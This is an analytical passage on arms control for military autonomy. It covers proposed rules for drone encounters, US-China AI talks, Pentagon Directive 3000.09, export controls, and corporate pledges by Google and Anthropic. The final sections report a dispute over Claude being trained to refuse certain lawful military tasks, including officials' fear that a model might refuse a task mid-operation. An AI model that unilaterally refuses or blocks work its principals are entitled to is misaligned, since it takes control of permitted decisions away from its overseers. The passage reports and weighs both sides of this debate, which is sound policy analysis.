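The core of Horowitz and Scharre's proposal is a set of rules of the road that a state would harm itself by breaking. The rule against refusing to take prisoners works this way, because an enemy who cannot surrender will fight to the death. They compared their rules to driving on the right, since a driver who knows what the others will do has no reason to swerve. The agreement need not be legally binding. They acknowledged that the rules for submarines had collapsed because obeying them was suicidal, and their proposal avoids that problem mainly by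 concentrating on peacetime and prewar crises.

A promise to shoot second would not necessarily have saved the patrol boats, because the first boat's software misidentified glint as a rocket and registered an attack. The rule would have to specify what counts as being fired upon. It could require confirmation from a different kind of sensor, or an actual hit. If two sensors each give a false alarm once in 1,000 encounters and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong together only once in a million. But glare might cause false alarms in a camera and a heat sensor at the same time, and waiting for a hit could mean losing the boat. A state would have to accept losing a few cheap craft, which is easier than accepting a first missile strike on a crewed ship.

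Marking is probably the weakest idea. Horowitz and Scharre thought it would need strong incentives for honesty, and it is hard to see what those would be. A military might mark a piloted boat as autonomous to scare others away, or hide the autonomy of a boat it wanted them to approach. Even an accurate mark could mislead, because many systems switch between modes and operators have sometimes misunderstood what their own systems were doing.

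Altmann and Sauer were sceptical of a more ambitious agreement among the great powers, which would have limited or even excluded encounters between swarms and put targets such as nuclear weapons off-limits. They thought no state with such weapons would accept such a large loss of military capability. Their objection applies to the off-limits zones, at least around Taiwan, but only weakly to notices, consultation and rules that let each side keep its whole fleet.

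Hardly anyone worked on the details of the agreement. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether it was feasible, about the price of 34 of the small drones the US Army is ordering. CNAS then held a workshop with people from governments, armed forces and AI companies. According to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, one participant thought people had spent more hours on confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems that day than in all previous years.

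The agreement was still a proposal in spring 2026, when Horowitz repeated it. The United States had meanwhile launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which encourages careful testing and training. Horowitz says 60 countries have endorsed it. China and Russia did not join, so the declaration did not create a communication channel between the forces most likely to encounter each other.

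### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China already had rules for encounters between crewed ships and aircraft. They agreed in 1998 to hold regular talks on maritime safety, and in 2014 on rules of behaviour at sea and in the air. Horowitz and Scharre noted that incidents continued. China also suspended several military channels in August 2022 to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. The two sides restored them only after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2023.

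The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Biden and Xi's statement on human control of nuclear weapons followed in November, when Biden had two months left in office. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that the official Chinese summary echoed the American one, but that it was unclear whether any further talks would follow. The two presidents also called for prudence in developing military AI, without saying what that would require.

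In September 2026 the Trump administration announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel is close to one part of what Horowitz and Scharre wanted, but it is unclear whether it would cover a clash between drones or only failures of civilian AI. Without agreed rules, the two sides would be left to argue about what should have happened.

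Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". In the same interview, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by "SI", or super intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Taken literally, the second, broader version would rule out most autonomous weapons, while the first would hardly affect them. For example, an autonomous patrol boat could return fire without breaching the first version, because it would not be launching a major operation and a human would have ordered it to sea.

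The American broadcaster VOA reported that no written statement from the meeting included the agreement, so nobody outside the room can tell which version Xi accepted, or whether he would describe it the same way. The official who announced it was not responsible for any weapons. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. This is the automation bias that Horowitz described, and the word "involved" does not prevent it.

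Liao also complained that concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or prolong a war were still lacking. A few do exist, including the five that Leys constructed in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* for a crisis between the United States and an adversary, and Altmann and Sauer's swarm scenario. But officials from both countries would need to work through such cases together before they could write a useful rule.

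### The most attainable early choice

An early agreement on incidents involving uncrewed craft would have required only a small change to history. In September 2015 the United States and China added an annex on encounters between aircraft to their 2014 rules, and they could have added another on uncrewed craft. They had an obvious occasion to do so in December 2016, when a Chinese navy crew picked up an American underwater drone near the Philippines while the ship that launched it was trying to recover it. China returned the drone five days later. Washington and Moscow could also have extended their 1972 agreement, as they did in 1973 to protect merchant ships.

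The technology did not prevent such an arrangement. The 1972 model was familiar, and Altmann had described the danger in 2004. A short annex could have covered every uncrewed craft without defining autonomy.

China could plausibly have accepted, but this is not certain. It had signed the 2014 rules and the annex, and in February 2020 a Chinese senior colonel, Zhou Bo, publicly recommended confidence-building measures on military AI, citing the 1972 agreement. But Chinese officials have long suspected that safety rules mainly make it easier for American forces to operate near China's coast. The Pentagon, for its part, might have resisted giving notice of where its drones would be. Both objections are about details, though. Neither government would have had to give up a weapon it wanted, and having to do so was the obstacle to almost every stronger proposal.

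Compliance would probably have been patchy. China's record suggests that it would have followed the rules on most days but stopped answering calls in some of the crises the rules were meant for. Russia's record of giving launch notices is more encouraging. An agreement that both sides kept only in quiet times would still have had some value, because programmers could have written the agreed distances and signals into the weapons' software, and these would have stayed in place during a crisis unless someone deliberately removed them.

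It is much harder to say how much danger the agreement would have removed. No clash between autonomous weapons is publicly known to have brought two great powers close to war, so there is no record of incidents that the agreement would have prevented. It may have brought no benefit by 2026. But encounters are about to become more frequent as the fleets grow, and officers who had met every year since 2016 would by now have known each other and settled some of the awkward questions. The agreement would have cost only a few diplomats' salaries, so it was worth making even though its benefit was uncertain.

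A political text restating the laws of war, like the one the United States proposed in 2021, was about as attainable but did less to address encounters at sea. The 2024 nuclear statement was even easier to agree on, and it covered a decision that neither president had intended to leave to a machine.

None of this would have slowed the build-up. Safer encounters might even have made it slightly easier for navies to send more uncrewed craft into disputed waters. The agreement would also have done nothing to stop a government that wanted to fight, because hotlines work by correcting mistakes. Altmann and Sauer argued that autonomous swarms make a deliberate attack more tempting, because they put few of the attacker's soldiers at risk, cost little and are hard to stop when they arrive from every direction at once.

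## Restraint by single states, suppliers and companies

China or Russia had to sign even a short annex on drone encounters. But a government can stop building a weapon or refuse to export its parts without a rival's agreement, and a company can turn down a contract. The effect of such a choice depends heavily on how everyone else responds.

### Restraint as a first move

Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, described in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) how one state's restraint might lead a rival to match it. A government would announce a small conciliatory step, carry it out on schedule whatever the other side said, and invite a response without demanding a particular one. It would keep enough weapons to deter an attack. It would take a larger step next if the rival responded, but retaliate just enough to restore the balance if the rival took advantage.

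Restraint by a single state has worked with nuclear weapons. In June 1963 John F. Kennedy said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others did not, and the treaty banning such tests followed in August. On 27 September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that he would scrap the Army's short-range nuclear weapons and take others off ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later, without a treaty or inspectors.

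Gorbachev's earlier attempt at restraint was less successful. He stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and extended the pause several times, but the Reagan administration kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

In a stag hunt, where both states prefer mutual restraint but each fears the other will arm, one state's first step can succeed by showing its rival that it is willing to hold back. But a rival that would rather be the only one armed may keep building. George H. W. Bush's nuclear cuts in 1991 were also easy to make, because many of the weapons he gave up had lost their purpose when the Soviet bloc in Europe collapsed.

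An American promise not to let drones choose their own targets would have been a poor first step, because China could not have verified that the United States was keeping it. China might still have made a similar promise. In April 2018 its delegation in Geneva supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. But its definition included only weapons that, among other criteria, nobody could stop once they had started. A promise based on that definition would have covered almost nothing either country planned to buy.

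### Nixon and biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, ordered the destruction of the American stockpile and limited research to defence. He did not make this conditional on Soviet action. The United States had a large programme and was giving up working weapons.

The United States lost little military strength by giving up biological weapons. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own troops, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. Nixon's advisers also worried that biological weapons could become a cheap way for poor countries to threaten rich ones, and that those countries would learn how to make them from an American programme. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, wanted the programme ended.

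Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons made it easier to conclude the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which almost every state has since joined. It did not restrain the Soviet Union, which secretly expanded its own programme after signing the convention. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of that programme, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and assumed that the Americans were hiding their work. So the renunciation did not reassure the Soviet Union, even though it was sincere and the United States kept to it.

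The Soviet deception did the United States little harm, because American security had never depended on biological weapons. Autonomous weapons seemed similarly unnecessary in 2012, since piloted drones and guided missiles could perform most of the same tasks and the United States was fighting opponents who could not jam them. Renouncing autonomous weapons then would have sacrificed little military capability, but by the middle of the decade the Pentagon was planning for a war with China in which its radio links might fail. A president who had renounced the weapons in 2012 would have faced strong pressure to reverse the decision before rivals had reciprocated.

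### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The United States regulated itself instead. In November 2012 Ashton Carter, then the deputy defence secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, and the Pentagon revised it in January 2023. The directive is an internal policy, so a later secretary can change it without congressional approval.

The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The armed services must test each system against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request further input from the operator.

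Many autonomous weapons need two rounds of approval on top of the ordinary process, one before formal development and one before fielding. In each round, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries have to agree. For weapons like those discussed earlier, the rules work out roughly as follows.

| Weapon | Extra senior approval? |
|---|---|
| Drone whose operator picks every target | No |
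| The same drone, modified to pick its own targets | Yes |
| Loitering munition that hunts radars by itself | Yes |
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles while the crew supervises | No |
| Supervised weapon that defends an uncrewed boat against drones or other boats | No |
| Mine | No, the directive does not cover mines |

The second row covers the switch from piloted to autonomous operation. Foreign inspectors would struggle to detect this switch, but the Pentagon can require its own engineers to report it. The fifth row leaves a gap, because an uncrewed patrol boat that fires back in a disputed strait could escape the extra review as long as an operator supervises it.

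The directive never prohibited autonomous weapons, despite news reports that it did. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) corrects this mistake and adds that the deputy secretary can waive the senior review for "urgent military need". The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the policy, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the revision. A 2018 American paper called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning could differ between weapons and even between functions of one weapon. Under this reading, an officer who decides where and when to release a drone may have exercised enough judgement without seeing the target.

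Experts interviewed by Breaking Defense (2023) thought the revision added no major limits but made a vague review process usable, with a flow chart and a working group to guide officials. The clearer procedure may have made it easier to get autonomous weapons approved.

It is hard to tell whether the directive ever stopped or delayed a weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. The prospect of review may have discouraged proposals, or the services may have had few to make. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons. Congress now requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, and notice of any waiver.

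On 5 June 2026 Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but by early December there had been no public report of a new version, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force.

Some senators want to prevent a defence secretary from changing the review process alone. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would write the review into law. The bill would also require a way to stop each weapon, records of how it selected its targets, and a database of failures and near misses. The House version is vaguer and leaves more decisions to the Pentagon. Both versions would still allow autonomous weapons,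 and the Senate's draft urges the Pentagon to take full advantage of them. The testing office that would do much of the checking faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

Congress could have passed a similar law soon after 2012. It would probably have made American weapons more predictable and so reduced the risk of an accident. There is little reason to think it would have slowed China or Russia, since neither published a comparable rule in response to the directive.

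### The Political Declaration and the summits

The United States tried to spread these internal rules abroad. In The Hague in February 2023, it presented a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and it issued a revised text that November. Governments that endorse the declaration promise to review weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train operators, test systems for clearly defined purposes, and keep the ability to switch those systems off. The declaration is not legally binding. The February draft also asked states to keep people in control of decisions on nuclear weapons, but the November text omitted this.

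By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, according to the Congressional Research Service. Most were American allies and partners. The declaration may have improved testing in some of their armed forces, but it included no commitment to buy fewer weapons, and China and Russia did not endorse it.

China took part in a series of summits on responsible military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea started. In The Hague in 2023, it joined the United States and dozens of other countries in endorsing a short "call to action". In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint", but China did not. At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of 20 principles, and both the United States and China declined.

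Ukraine was among the signatories in A Coruña, along with Britain, France, Germany and South Korea. It could apparently accept the principles while at war, which suggests that they demanded little. Reuters quoted delegates who said that strained relations between Washington and Europe had made some governments reluctant to sign. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments wanted responsible limits but not to restrict themselves while their adversaries went ahead.

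The number of signatures fell as the weapons became more useful, even though the texts stayed voluntary. An earlier start might have kept both powers involved for longer. China's signature in 2023 is some evidence for this, but the text did not require China to give anything up.

### Chips, parts and drone exports

A supplier can slow a foreign build-up without the buyer's consent if the buyer cannot get the goods elsewhere. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, but small drones do not need them, and China makes more drones, and more of most drone parts, than any other country.

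Russia looked more vulnerable. In August 2022 the Royal United Services Institute reported that 27 Russian weapons and military systems recovered in Ukraine contained at least 450 kinds of foreign-made components, most from American companies. CNN reported in January 2023 that 40 of the 52 components Ukrainians had removed from an Iranian Shahed-136 attack drone appeared to come from 13 American firms.

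This evidence shows that Russia and Iran depended on Western electronics, but not that the makers knowingly sold to them or that a ban would have cut off their supply. Many of the parts are cheap, have thousands of civilian uses and pass through several distributors. Russia kept building drones after Western governments tightened controls in 2022, using parts that arrived through third countries at higher prices.

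Raising the price of guidance can matter, but less than one might expect. Suppose, using invented prices, that a piloted drone costs $500 and hits 15 per cent of the time, so each hit costs about $3,300. A $150 guidance kit raises the hit rate to 75 per cent and cuts the cost of a hit to about $870. If export controls mean the kit has to be smuggled in at triple the price, a hit costs about $1,270, which is still less than half the cost without guidance. But if good pilots already hit 43 per cent of the time, their hits cost about $1,160 each, and the smuggled kit is not worth buying unless pilots are scarce. Controls would therefore have discouraged mainly armies with skilled crews from buying guidance, while the armies that most needed it would have paid the extra.

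Suppliers have more leverage when the parts are specialised. In October 2020 Canada suspended exports of the cameras that Turkey's Bayraktar TB2 drones used to find targets, and it cancelled the permits the next spring after concluding that Azerbaijan had used them in Nagorno-Karabakh. Turkey already had a domestic camera in development and began fitting it to the drone. The American drone maker Skydio lost its battery supplier when China sanctioned it in October 2024. It rationed customers to one battery per drone and did not expect a replacement supplier until the following spring. Both buyers worked around the loss within months, and both had a new reason to avoid relying on the same supplier again.

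China was the only country that could have restricted small drones on a large scale. Its companies dominated the market for cheap airframes, motors and batteries, and Beijing introduced controls on some drones and parts in 2023. DJI, the largest maker, had suspended sales to Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but resellers kept both armies supplied. Stricter Chinese controls in 2018 could have delayed Ukraine by a year or more and might have delayed the American plans for cheap drones as well. Russia would have had a better chance than Ukraine of obtaining exceptions, so the controls might have mainly weakened the defender, which would have been a questionable success for arms control.

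Meanwhile, the United States was loosening its export rules for larger drones. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among exporting countries, created a strong presumption against selling drones that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. In July 2020 the Trump administration decided to stop applying that presumption to drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour, including the Reaper. In September 2025 the United States announced that it would treat large drones more like crewed aircraft than missiles.

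American officials argued that the old restraint had only helped competitors. They were partly right, because Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates bought armed drones from China when the United States refused to sell to them. But the substitutes were sometimes worse, and Jordan put its Chinese drones up for sale in 2019 after only a few years. The old rules probably delayed some buyers and left others with inferior aircraft. The rules had little to do with autonomy, since people steered nearly all of these drones.

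### Google's pledge

Google worked for the Pentagon on Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. In spring 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a protest letter and about a dozen resigned. In June the company said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons.

Leaving Project Maven cost Google money and probably made other technology firms more cautious for a few years. The project continued with other contractors. The best known, the data-analysis company Palantir, won a contract worth up to $480 million in May 2024 for the system that grew out of Maven. No public evidence shows that Google's departure delayed the project by more than a few months.

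Google removed the pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. No law or contract prevented the company from doing so. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and his colleague James Manyika wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should be ahead. That December the Pentagon launched its new AI platform with Google's Gemini model.

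### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon also bought AI from Anthropic, under a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic allowed the armed forces to use its model Claude for weapons development, foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, according to *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), a report on the conservative news site RedState. The company excluded mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons.

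In January 2026 Pete Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without human oversight, but wrote that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. The Pentagon replied that a private supplier should not decide which lawful missions the armed forces could carry out. Officials also feared that a model might refuse a task during an operation. This fear grew after Anthropic raised concerns about the use of Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

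Both positions are defensible, and the Pentagon could have settled the matter by buying from another supplier, but the administration went much further. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar military contractors from working with it (Congressional Research Service, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026).

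The courts then split. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, called the designation "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different statute. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law concerned the company's actions, not its motives, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. They found that the Pentagon could treat Anthropic as a risk because it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department,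 but does not bar the company from the rest of the government. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

The reasoning could apply to any company that builds refusals into a model it sells to the Pentagon. Trump's June memorandum adds to the pressure. It tells agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, apart from temporary exceptions.

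### Whether refusal only changes the supplier

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the February order. It said it shared Anthropic's main concerns, and it published a clause barring its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 requires human judgement, which American officials distinguish from control, so the clause may prohibit very little. Court filings in June showed that the armed forces had also used a version of Grok, made by xAI, in Maven during the war with Iran.

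A programme stops only if every capable supplier refuses. Suppose that five companies could do the work and that each has an 80 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so even a strong taboo across the industry would leave the Pentagon with about a two-in-three chance of finding a supplier. Unanimous refusal is more likely if companies follow one another's example, and less likely if each refusal makes the contract more valuable to the next bidder. OpenAI's quick agreement looks more like the second case.

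Refusal can still cause delay when a model is much better than its rivals or when staff have built their work around it. It can also affect the terms the next company gets. OpenAI might have asked for less if Anthropic had not made autonomous weapons a public issue. Replacing Claude surely took the Pentagon time and money, but nobody has published an estimate, and the delay may not have affected drones at all.

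The guidance software in small drones is different from Claude and made by other firms. A pledge by Google in 2018 or by Anthropic in 2026 could therefore have limited how armed forces analyse intelligence and choose targets at headquarters, but would have had little effect on the small drones being delivered by the hundred thousand. Only refusals by companies such as Shield AI and Auterion, whose main business is selling autonomy to armed forces, could have slowed those deliveries.
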